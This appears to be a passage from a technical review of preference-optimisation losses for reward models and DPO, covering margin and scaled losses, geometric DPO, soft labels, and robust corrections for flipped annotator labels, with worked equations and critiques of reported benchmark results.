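In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used the same human ratings to compare two uses of preference strength: as a gap inside the sigmoid and as a weight on the loss. Three to five annotators judged each pair and graded their preference as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result to get a strength m. They dropped pairs with wide disagreement and pairs where m was zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training, each with an m of 1, 2 or 3.

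They then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model with three losses:

plain: −log sigmoid(d)

margin: −log sigmoid(d − m)

scaled: −m × log sigmoid(d)

The scaled loss is the hard-label loss with a confidence weight of m. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, both for models trained directly from the Llama model and for models that started from a reward model trained to predict helpfulness ratings:

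| Loss | From Llama | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The ratings model itself scored 93.0%, so only the scaled loss improved on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss makes the best use of preference strength, though it led both columns by only about one point. For each loss, they tried three learning rates and several checkpoints and reported the best RewardBench score. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the best scaled model from 93.7% to 92.7%, so filtering the data mattered about as much as choosing the loss. Because the dataset excludes near-ties, the comparison does not show how to handle them.

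Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss may spoil correct predictions. When the winner leads by 1 and the strength is 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss only 0.94. But training depends on the slope of the loss, not its height, and there the two are almost equal:

| Margin d, strength 3 | Plain multiplier | Margin multiplier | Scaled multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
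| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The two losses differ more at the ends of the range, where the scaled loss pushes almost three times as hard on a serious mistake and the margin loss keeps pushing on pairs that the model already gets right. The margin loss on a pair never pushes that pair's own margin down, so any damage to correct predictions must come through the parameters that pairs share.

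The researchers also tried the three losses in DPO, but the scores are too close to support their conclusion that the scaled version performed best. On Arena-Hard, plain, margin and scaled DPO scored 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, each uncertain by nearly three points. The margin version could hardly have worked as intended, because its best setting had beta at 0.001. At that setting, the two responses' log-ratios would have to differ by 1,000 for the margin to reach even 1. If the margins stayed near zero, the multipliers were about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three strengths, so the required gap acted as a mild weight.

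### Gaps computed by a model

Human strength ratings cost money, and several later methods instead calculate the gap from a model's outputs. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) bases it on the reward model's confidence. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) adds a reward model to DPO for a similar purpose, and *AMaPO* (2025) is another adaptive-margin method for DPO-style training.

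Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give larger gaps to pairs that the reward model finds hard. For every winner i and loser j in a batch, they calculate a cost:

cost = ½ × similarity of the two texts + ½ × (1 − sigmoid(score(i) − score(j)))

An optimal transport algorithm then matches the batch's winners with its losers at a low total transport cost, and each winner's share of that cost becomes its gap. This reverses Llama 2's approach. The two carpet answers share the same three steps, so Llama 2's annotators would probably have given them a low grade and therefore a small gap, whereas APLOT would tend to give them a large one. A large gap is reasonable when one of two similar responses is definitely better, but when people are split, it makes training push hardest on the least certain labels.

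Using Gemma-2B and 40,000 comparisons, Li and colleagues report large gains:

| Loss | Same kind of data | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Fixed gap of 1 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 66.1% |
| Smoothed labels | 68.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| APLOT | 73.8% | 81.3% | 74.1% |

The other three rows come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the improvement. It is also hard to see how the gaps alone could add 11 points on HHH-Alignment. No cost can exceed 1, and the paper's formulas give each winner a weight of 1/N in a batch of N, so no gap can exceed 1/N. For a batch of 128, that limit is 0.008, which would leave the loss almost unchanged. Even if the code rescales the weights to add up to 1 for each winner, no gap can exceed the fixed gap in the second row.

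Two methods from 2026 move further away from the annotator's strength of preference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives a gap for DPO from a constrained version of the reinforcement learning objective:

g = gamma × (1 / policy(A) + 1 / policy(B))

This policy is the optimal one, which nobody knows in advance, so the method uses the reference model's probabilities instead. The gap is large when the reference model assigns both responses low probability, however strongly people prefer one of them. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets a single threshold from a quantile of the reward gaps before training and leaves per-comparison thresholds to future work. Neither paper tests whether human strength ratings belong inside or outside the sigmoid.

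### Multiplying the margin: geometric DPO

Geometric DPO (GDPO) uses the target t to shrink the margin instead of shifting it. The method comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, which orders each pair so that t is at least one half. It replaces the likelihoods of A and B in the DPO loss with weighted geometric averages of the two:

winner = policy(A)^t × policy(B)^(1 − t) / Z1

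loser = policy(A)^(1 − t) × policy(B)^t / Z2

Z1 and Z2 are normalising constants. When t is 1, the averages are simply A and B, and when t is 0.5 they are identical apart from the constants. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log winner − log loser = (2t − 1) × [log policy(A) − log policy(B)] − log(Z1 / Z2)

The next step is to drop the last term. The paper treats the normalising constants as fixed because they are hard to estimate. Doing the same for the reference model and multiplying by beta leaves the ordinary DPO margin times 2t − 1:

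loss = −log sigmoid((2t − 1) × d)

The ratio of the dropped "constants" changes as the policy shifts probability towards preferred responses, because each is a sum over pairs of responses with the preferred response first. GDPO is therefore a new loss motivated by geometric averaging, not an exact consequence of it.

The gradient contains the factor twice:

gradient multiplier = (2t − 1) × (1 − sigmoid((2t − 1) × d))

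For any target above 0.5, the multiplier is positive at every margin, so GDPO has no finite optimum either. At t = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 at every margin, and the pair has no effect on training. (The gradient approaches zero for such pairs, although the paper's abstract says the loss does.) The soft-target loss instead pulls a tied pair's margin back to zero, which the paper describes as an unnecessary update.

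At a margin of zero, the multiplier is t − 0.5, the same as for a soft target or a weight of 2t − 1. The methods differ later in training, and GDPO plays down close pairs only early on. If training takes steps of size 0.1 directly on the margin, starting from zero, then after 100 steps a certain win has a margin of about 2.2 and a pair with a target of 0.6 has a margin of about 0.95. After 1,000 steps, the certain win has reached 4.6, but the close pair has reached 6.5. GDPO multiplies the close pair's margin by 0.2 inside the sigmoid, so the pair still counts as poorly fitted long after the model has become confident.

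GDPO also needs a larger beta than DPO because the factor 2t − 1 reduces each pair's effective beta. If the factor averages 0.5 across the dataset, a nominal beta of 0.1 acts roughly like 0.05, and the gradients shrink too. On one dataset, DPO worked best with a beta of 0.1 and GDPO with 0.3. At those settings, a pair with a target of 2/3 has the same effective beta under both methods. Pairs with higher targets start with larger gradients than in DPO and pairs with lower targets start with smaller ones, which the paper describes as implicit filtering.

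Geometric averaging does not always change the margin. When the paper applies it to IPO, the result is the ordinary IPO loss multiplied by a confidence weight, (2t − 1)², so the optimal margin is the same as when the win is certain.

### Experiments with AI-generated soft labels

The researchers tested GDPO on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model. They computed the soft labels from the token probabilities of a larger model, PaLM 2-L, averaging over both orders of the responses. For plain DPO, they rounded these labels to a winner and a loser.

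They used six datasets. In the usual collections of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the labels tended to cluster near certainty or near an even split, so the researchers built new pairs by matching the original preferred responses with responses from PaLM 2-L. They did the same for Plasma Plan, a collection of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks, and made two subsets of it: Skewed, which has no targets of 0.8 or above, and Stairs, in which higher targets are progressively rarer.

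PaLM 2-L also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's response to one from PaLM 2-L (first figure) and to one from GPT-4 (second figure).

| Dataset | DPO | Soft-target DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% / 4.0% | 17.2% / 3.8% | 19.3% / 4.7% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% / 16.2% | 83.3% / 16.1% | 88.9% / 19.8% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% / 41.0% | 75.0% / 39.5% | 77.7% / 43.3% |
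| Plasma Plan | 83.2% / 66.2% | 76.0% / 35.7% | 85.5% / 72.4% |
| Skewed | 84.8% / 67.6% | 68.6% / 44.6% | 86.9% / 72.4% |
| Stairs | 82.8% / 65.9% | 73.2% / 46.2% | 84.3% / 68.9% |

GDPO performed best in every comparison. Soft-target DPO did much worse than plain DPO on the three planning datasets, where moderate targets are common. On the original pairs from the first three collections, the three methods were within about 2.5 points of each other against GPT-4. Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters gave the same ranking as PaLM on the planning data.

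Soft-target DPO nevertheless learned the preferences best. The researchers used each policy's margins to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. All three methods did well on pairs like those in training, which matched a human plan with one from PaLM 2-L. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 61.6% when GPT-4 plans replaced the human ones, and to 66.3% when GPT-3.5 plans did. GDPO's accuracy fell less than DPO's, and soft-target DPO had the highest average accuracy.

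### Objective mismatch

The paper calls this an "objective mismatch" between modelling preferences and generating text. The soft-target loss fits the preference probabilities accurately, but greedy decoding uses only the most probable token at each step. If the reference model's distribution peaks at mediocre responses, an accurate but moderate correction may not move the peak.

A toy problem with 100 actions illustrates the idea. The reward rises linearly from the first action to the last, and the training data have two peaks, around actions 20 and 70. The researchers drew 500,000 training examples, fitted a reward with each loss, and calculated the policy as

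policy(y) ∝ data(y) × e^(reward(y))

The soft-target policy kept its highest peak in the low-reward region, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to high-reward actions.

But this formula is also the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with beta equal to 1. If the soft-target loss recovers the true rewards, its policy is optimal for that objective and stays near the data because of the penalty. DPO and GDPO reach higher rewards by exaggerating the differences between actions, which has much the same effect as lowering beta. A developer who wants more reward could keep the accurate rewards and lower beta explicitly.

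The result on the toy problem also depends on how the hard labels were made. If they had been sampled from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, DPO would have learned nearly the same rewards as the soft-target loss, because the two have the same expected loss. Its result was different, which suggests that its labels always marked the more probable winner. This was certainly true in the language experiments, where the researchers rounded the judge's probabilities.

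That matters because PaLM 2-L both labelled the training data and judged the responses. The win rates count a response as a win whenever PaLM 2-L gives it a probability of at least one half, so they favour policies that move as far as possible in the direction PaLM 2-L prefers. On Plasma Plan, with GPT-4 as the opponent, averaging PaLM 2-L's probabilities instead of counting wins shrinks GDPO's lead over DPO from 6.2 points to 1.6. Soft-target DPO still trails by about nine points, so counting wins does not fully explain its deficit. PaLM 2-L agreed with human judges on 81% of a set of plans, so a policy could still exploit preferences specific to PaLM 2-L.

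The judge may favor longer plans. Its prompt asked it to look for complete and informative plans, and the win rates do not adjust for length. In the paper's two examples comparing these methods, the plans from soft-target DPO had 3 and 6 steps, those from DPO had 6 and 8, and those from GDPO had 7 and 11. Two examples are weak evidence, but the experiments do not rule out length as a simpler explanation for the win rates.

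Differences in beta also make the methods harder to compare. On every dataset except the Reddit summaries, DPO and soft-target DPO used 0.1 and GDPO used 0.3. The researchers searched over beta for both DPO and GDPO on Plasma Plan, so that comparison is reasonably fair. They report no search for soft-target DPO, although beta determines how far its policy moves before the margin reaches its target. On the Reddit summaries, where all three methods used 0.5, GDPO led soft-target DPO by only 2.1 points against PaLM 2-L and 0.9 against GPT-4.

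The explanation depends on greedy decoding, but the researchers used it throughout. Sampling from the same policies at a higher temperature would test the explanation directly. If soft-target DPO does worse because of the peak of its distribution, its deficit should shrink when the model samples from the whole distribution.

The deficit does not appear in every setting. When the researchers trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data together, soft-target DPO beat plain DPO by 72.7% to 71.6% on helpfulness and 72.4% to 70.3% on harmlessness, and GDPO scored about a point higher still. Each setting in the paper has a single training run, and the researchers also used PaLM 2-L's ratings to choose which checkpoint to report. The results are good evidence that an AI judge rates GDPO above the other two methods at these settings, but they do not show that fitting preference probabilities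 accurately makes a language model write worse.

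## Correcting the loss for labels that may be wrong

Soft targets, confidence weights and gaps inside the sigmoid all treat the recorded winner as the response the annotator preferred. But annotators sometimes record the wrong winner because they click the wrong button, misread the prompt or stop paying attention. A developer who knows roughly how often this happens can build that rate into the loss.

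### The flip model

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give every recorded winner the same chance of being wrong. This flip rate, epsilon, is below one half and does not depend on the prompt, the responses or the annotator. If people truly prefer A with probability p, the label names A with probability

recorded probability = (1 − epsilon) × p + epsilon × (1 − p)

If p = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.2, then out of 100 votes, 90 are for A and 10 are for B. Of these, 18 votes for A are recorded as B and 2 votes for B are recorded as A, so A wins 72 + 2 = 74% of the labels. The plain loss fits that percentage, which gives a margin of 1.05 instead of the true 2.20.

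Label flips multiply the distance between A's preference probability and one half by 1 − 2 epsilon, which here reduces it from 0.40 to 0.24. Even if everyone preferred A, the recorded probability would be only 0.8, and the uncorrected loss would reach its minimum at a margin of 1.39.

### Three losses from one model

Let d be the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, and write s for sigmoid(d). The most direct correction is the exact likelihood of the noisy label:

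loss = −log [(1 − epsilon) × s + epsilon × (1 − s)]

gradient multiplier = (1 − 2 epsilon) × s × (1 − s) / (epsilon + (1 − 2 epsilon) × s)

The average of this loss over many labels is lowest when the bracketed term equals the recorded rate of 0.74, which requires s = 0.9. The multiplier approaches zero as s approaches 0 or 1. When the model gives the recorded winner only a 1% chance, the most likely explanation is that the label was flipped, so the label barely changes the margin.

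Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, follows from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the bracket gives an upper bound on the exact loss:

loss = −(1 − epsilon) × log s − epsilon × log(1 − s)

gradient multiplier = 1 − epsilon − s

cDPO is the soft-target loss with the same target, 0.8, for every recorded winner. Minimising an upper bound on a loss need not minimise the loss itself. The labels already contain the noise, and cDPO smooths them again. The average target for A is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, which gives a margin of 0.59. Label noise reduces A's lead over one half from 0.40 to 0.24, and the smoothing reduces it further to 0.144. A target of 0.8 would be right for a model that memorises a single label on a pair with one definite answer,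 because the label then has an 80% chance of being correct.

Robust DPO (rDPO) starts from the opposite end, by asking for a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true label. Let L1 = −log s be the loss if the recorded winner is right and L2 = −log(1 − s) the loss if the other response should have won. We need numbers a and b such that a × L1 + b × L2 has the right average:

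(1 − epsilon) × a + epsilon × b = 1

(1 − epsilon) × b + epsilon × a = 0

Solving for a and b gives

loss = [(1 − epsilon) × L1 − epsilon × L2] / (1 − 2 epsilon)

gradient multiplier = (1 − epsilon) / (1 − 2 epsilon) − s

With epsilon = 0.2, this is a soft-target loss whose targets, 4/3 for the recorded winner and −1/3 for the loser, fall outside the range of a probability. Their average is a valid probability. For example, a response recorded as the winner 74% of the time has an average target of 0.74 × 4/3 − 0.26 × 1/3 = 0.9.

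| Loss, epsilon = 0.2 | Probability fitted when p = 0.9 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| cDPO | 0.644 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 |

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact likelihood is biased because its average differs from the clean loss. This bias changes the loss's value, but Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that, with the correct flip probabilities, the exact likelihood has the same minimiser as the plain loss on clean labels.

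The multipliers show how differently the two unbiased routes to 2.20 behave on a single label:

| Margin d | Plain | Exact likelihood | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

DPO training usually starts at a margin of zero, where every corrected loss gives an update in the same direction as the plain loss and only the step size differs. Early in training, rDPO is therefore equivalent to plain DPO with a higher learning rate.

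Both recoveries depend on the right epsilon. Suppose the recorded preference rate is 0.74 and the true flip rate is 0.2. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 0.1, the fitted probability is (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.8 and the margin is 1.39. An assumed rate of 0.25 gives a probability of 0.98 and a margin of 3.89, and from 0.26 upwards there is no finite optimum. Overestimating the noise is therefore much more dangerous than underestimating it. The labels on a pair cannot determine the flip rate, because a recorded rate of 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with 20% flips, p = 0.8 with 10% flips, and p = 0.74 with none.

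### What robust DPO costs

Unbiasedness comes at the price of variance. A vote for A and a vote for B have rDPO multipliers that differ by 1 / (1 − 2 epsilon) instead of 1, so the variance of the gradient multiplier is

variance = recorded probability × (1 − recorded probability) / (1 − 2 epsilon)²

In the worked example, this is 0.53, compared with 0.09 for clean labels and 0.19 for the plain loss on the noisy labels. A flip rate of 0.4 would raise the 0.53 to 6.1, about 68 times the value for clean labels.

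The other cost appears when a model can memorise single labels. Since L2 = L1 + d, the rDPO loss on one recorded pair is

loss = −log s − d × epsilon / (1 − 2 epsilon)

A soft target adds a penalty on the margin, whereas rDPO adds a reward, which is one third per unit when epsilon is 0.2. The rDPO loss on a single pair is therefore unbounded below. After 1,000 gradient steps of size 0.1 taken directly on the margin, the margin reaches about 4.6 under the plain loss and about 35 under rDPO. The rDPO loss is also unbounded below for a group of pairs that share a margin if more than 80% of their labels agree. *Provably Robust DPO* rules this out by assuming bounded scores, but a large language model trained for several passes on one label per prompt has no such bound. The exact likelihood keeps the loss on a single label between 0.22 and 1.61 at the same epsilon, but it is not convex in the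 margin, and a model that starts out confidently wrong will learn slowly from correct labels.

### The 2024 bound and how it has held up

Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for rDPO when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, as when training changes only the last layer. With k parameters and n comparisons, the distance from the best parameters is at most of order

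sqrt(k / n) / (1 − 2 epsilon)

This leaves out a factor that depends on beta and on the size of the scores. To guarantee the same accuracy as with clean labels, rDPO needs 1 / (1 − 2 epsilon)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. The result requires a known flip rate and a reference model whose responses cover all the features. For neural networks, the bound contains a term that more data does not remove.

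Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they used a reward model and reinforcement learning instead, the average reward was 0.94 with the same correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.78 with the plain loss. The true winner was always the response with the higher reward, so p was 1 on every pair. The experiment therefore shows that rDPO can withstand many flipped labels, but it doesn't test whether rDPO recovers a probability such as 0.9.

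The flip rate in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data was unknown. Of the four values tested, 0.1 gave rDPO the best accuracy, and it was used for cDPO too. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses improved over the starting model by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO.

rDPO did less well in later tests. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained on preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, without adding flips. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, rDPO scored 28.1% with Mistral-7B and 37.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 28.5% and 40.8% for plain DPO. When *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* flipped labels at random and gave both corrections the true flip rate, rDPO beat DPO and cDPO did worse than DPO, as the algebra predicts. Xu and colleagues made flips depend on the responses, and at 40% flips on UltraFeedback,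 rDPO's ranking accuracy dropped to 47.7%, below chance. So rDPO seems to work roughly as claimed when the noise matches its assumptions, but there is little evidence that it helps on ordinary data.

Plain DPO often still works on noisy data, for reasons that are less obvious. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses plain DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method called SLiC after a limited number of training steps. It models the network's internal representations as two clusters on a sphere, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays near zero until the flip rate is close to one half, then rises roughly linearly towards 50%. For less separated data, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2 epsilon)², the same factor as in the rDPO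 bound.

Im and Li measured only whether the model ranks a pair correctly. Random flips at a rate below one half never change which response wins more often. For example, a flip rate of 0.2 lowers a preference probability of 0.9 to 0.74, which is still above one half. More data may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants correct rankings, but correct probabilities require a correction. In their tests with Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI's own inclinations, accuracy held up at higher flip rates on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two kinds of statement were well separated, than on "desire to remove safety precautions". They left corrected losses to future work.

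### Deciding which labels are wrong

A single flip rate for the whole dataset treats a careless label on an easy pair the same as a careful label on a hard one. Several methods try to distinguish the two, and most of them judge each label with the model being trained. CW-PO instead took its weights from a separate annotator model.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) filters out pairs with suspect labels. It gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss over both the weights and the model. The best weights are always 0 or 1, so the method keeps the pairs with the smallest losses and drops the rest. It alternates this filtering with training, and samples new responses to make up for some of the data it removes.

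The plain loss is a poor filter. Liang and colleagues show that with 30% flips and true preferences of 60%, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values before clean labels are sure to have lower losses than flipped ones. They therefore change the gradient as well, to

gradient multiplier = 4 alpha / (1 + alpha)² × (1 − s) × (1 + alpha × s)

With alpha at 6, for example, the push is strongest when the model gives the recorded winner a 42% chance, and about half as strong when that chance is near zero. ROPO can remove a label's effect on training, but it never trains the model to prefer the recorded loser.

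FA-DPO, a method by Xu and colleagues, uses the exact likelihood with a separate flip rate, epsilon, for each comparison. A logistic regression predicts epsilon from the responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Every feature is symmetric, so swapping the responses doesn't change the prediction. If epsilon exceeds one half, the factor 1 − 2 epsilon becomes negative and training pushes the policy towards the recorded loser. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

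The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the ranking accuracy on clean test pairs, followed by the win rate against the model before preference training.

| Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 / 67.0 | 67.2 / 66.7 | 70.1 / 65.6 | 70.8 / 66.8 | 73.1 / 66.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 59.0 / 66.1 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 58.9 / 65.6 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
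| 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 54.1 / 67.3 | 70.8 / 69.8 |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely falls, but the test favors it. Xu and colleagues chose the flips with a logistic model on the same kind of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold. FA-DPO could therefore learn the pattern, although they gave it only the length features to learn from. Real mistakes may be much harder to predict from length. DPO's win rate rises from 56.4% to 64.4% as its ranking accuracy falls to nearly chance, so on this dataset the win rate is a poor measure of whether the model learned the right preferences.

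RE-PO judges each label by how well it fits the model and by who gave it. If annotator k reports the true preference with probability eta, Bayes' rule gives the probability c that the label is correct:

c = eta × s / (eta × s + (1 − eta) × (1 − s))

The log-odds of c equal d plus the log-odds of eta. A 90% reliable annotator has log-odds of 2.20, so when the model contradicts one of their labels with a margin of −2.20, the label is equally likely to be right or wrong. RE-PO then uses c as a soft target and updates each annotator's eta towards the average c of their labels. This is expectation-maximisation, the same alternating scheme that RGPO used for reliability.

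The gradient multiplier is c − s. Substituting the formula for c gives the exact-likelihood multiplier with epsilon = 1 − eta. For any annotator with eta above one half, this multiplier is positive at every margin, so a doubtful label has a weaker effect on training but does not reverse its direction. *RE-PO* describes a very low c as reversing it. When a dataset has no annotator identities, RE-PO is the exact likelihood with a single learned flip rate.

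On the UltraFeedback-based pairs, which lack annotator identities, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. The Mistral result is sensitive to the initial eta, which was 0.9; starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. On MultiPref, with a separate eta for each annotator, the score rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama.

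*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) found no such gain from RE-PO. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, RE-PO's win rate against plain DPO averaged 49.2%, compared with 46.7% for ROPO and 60.5% for PLC-DPO. (The paper also reports a score for "rDPO", but it cites a different paper for that baseline, which may not be robust DPO.) PLC-DPO standardises each margin by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. It uses the result to compute weights for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie, which it applies respectively to the plain loss, the reversed loss and a loss that pulls the margin to zero. If the average margin is positive, subtracting it can make a pair count as evidence of a flip even when the model mildly agrees with the label.

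### Reliability-weighted DPO

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) gives every comparison its own reliability r between 0 and 1. The paper calls it a weight, but it is not a confidence weight, since it does not multiply the loss. It enters the likelihood of the label:

probability of the label = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − s) = ½ + (r − ½) × m

Here m = 2s − 1 measures the agreement between model and label and ranges from −1 to 1. The expression is linear in r. At r = 1 it is ordinary DPO, at r = ½ the label carries no information, and at r = 0 the label is reversed. This is again the flip model, with epsilon = 1 − r for each pair.

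With a free parameter for every label, the model could explain anything by setting r to 0 wherever it disagrees. So RW-DPO charges for distrust. Let u = −log r, which is zero for a fully trusted label. The penalty is

lambda × u − u² / (2a), for u up to a × lambda

a × lambda² / 2, beyond that

The penalty starts with slope lambda, so small disagreements do not justify the penalty and most labels keep r at exactly 1. The slope then falls to zero, after which further distrust adds no penalty. This is why r can reach 0 even though −log r becomes infinite there.

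Training begins with an ordinary DPO fit and then alternates. To update r, the method replaces the penalty by its tangent at the current r, whose slope is v = max(0, lambda + log(r) / a), and minimises

−log [½ + (r − ½) × m] − v × log r

Setting the derivative to zero gives a closed form:

- If m is zero or positive, r = 1.
- If m is negative and v is positive, r = v × (1 − m) / (2 × |m| × (1 + v)), or 1 if that is smaller.
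- If m is negative and v is zero, r = 0.

This step computes m from a standardised margin, which is the raw margin divided by a robust estimate of the spread of all margins, without subtracting the mean. A developer sets lambda by choosing a cutoff on the standardised margin. With a cutoff of 1, the first update does not change any label that the model contradicts by a standardised margin of less than 1.

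Reversing a label takes several updates of r. Suppose the cut is 1 and the penalty flattens at r = 0.3. If the model contradicts a label by 3 units and the margin stays fixed, successive updates lower r from 1 to 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24. At 0.24 the penalty is flat and v is zero, so the next update sets r to 0. For a label contradicted by 1.5 units, r settles at about 0.71. Between updates of r, the policy trains with the exact-likelihood multiplier, which changes sign when r drops below one half.

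In simulations with known flips on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the clean labels, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips and 15% of the clean labels. With random flips, the relative error in the estimated parameters was 0.381 for RW-DPO and 0.632 for plain DPO, but the exact likelihood with one global flip rate had nearly the same error as RW-DPO, 0.385. The direction of the estimated parameters determines the rankings, and the error in direction was almost the same for RW-DPO and plain DPO, so nearly all the improvement was in the size of the margins.

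The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with some labels flipped at random. A reward model judged responses to 2,000 prompts against those of DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means the flips did no net harm. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
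| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, the two methods that judge each label, hold steady while the others decline, but the reason is less clear. These runs used a setting that keeps r above one half, so RW-DPO weakened suspect labels but reversed none. It flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO did just as well, although the same paper found that its corrections landed on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Cho and colleagues, however, report that PLC-DPO's flip weights do rank flipped pairs above clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 where guessing would give 0.5. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been deliberately flipped. If a method can hold its win rate without finding the flips, some of the benefit probably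 comes from restraining the margins in general.

### What one label can reveal

RW-DPO's modest detection rate is partly a matter of principle. Suppose a method knows the true margin d and must decide from one label whether that label is a faithful report or a reversed one, with both equally likely beforehand. The best rule is to suspect the label when it names the less popular response. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that no rule has an error rate below

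1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is the probability that a person genuinely prefers the less popular response. It is 40% for the carpet question, which has a margin of 0.41, and falls to 10% at a margin of 2.20 and 1% at 4.60. For every label in a dataset of 20,000 to be right, the margins would have to be around log(20,000), or 9.9, which means a person would prefer the more popular response with probability 99.995%.

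Flips usually affect fewer than half of the labels, but the same difficulty remains. In the example with p = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.2, 26 of every 100 votes are for B, of which 18 are flips and 8 are real. A method that reverses all 26 is wrong about the 8 real ones. On the carpet question with the same flip rate, 44 of every 100 labels would be for B, and 32 of those would be real.

### Correcting errors or erasing disagreement

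The main objection to these methods is that they can treat real votes, such as those for B, as errors. A model learns mostly from majority opinion, so a label that contradicts its prediction may come from an annotator who holds a minority view. Weakening or reversing such labels makes the model more confident in the majority view, which makes later dissenting labels even more likely to be treated as errors.

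A global correction can do similar damage. Suppose 26% of people prefer B and every label is correct. If a developer assumes a 20% flip rate, a model trained with rDPO will learn to predict that only 10% prefer B. Reversing every vote for B would lower that prediction to zero.

The usual evidence for a high flip rate could also reflect real differences of opinion. In the original DPO study, volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time. A 77–23 split of opinion would produce that rate, but so would a flip rate of about 23% if every pair has one right answer. Cao and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of preference pairs are "corrupted or inconsistent", which could describe either wrong labels or differences of opinion.

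Per-comparison correction can tolerate real disagreement if the model's margins reflect how people actually divide. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the less popular response still gets some votes, and RW-DPO leaves mild contradictions alone. If people split 60–40 in favor of A, a vote for B contradicts the model only slightly. But hard-label training on one vote per pair tends to inflate the margins. RW-DPO also measures contradiction relative to the spread of margins in the dataset, so its cutoff doesn't correspond to a fixed split of votes. In a dataset full of close questions, it can treat a label as doubtful even when the margin against it is fairly small.

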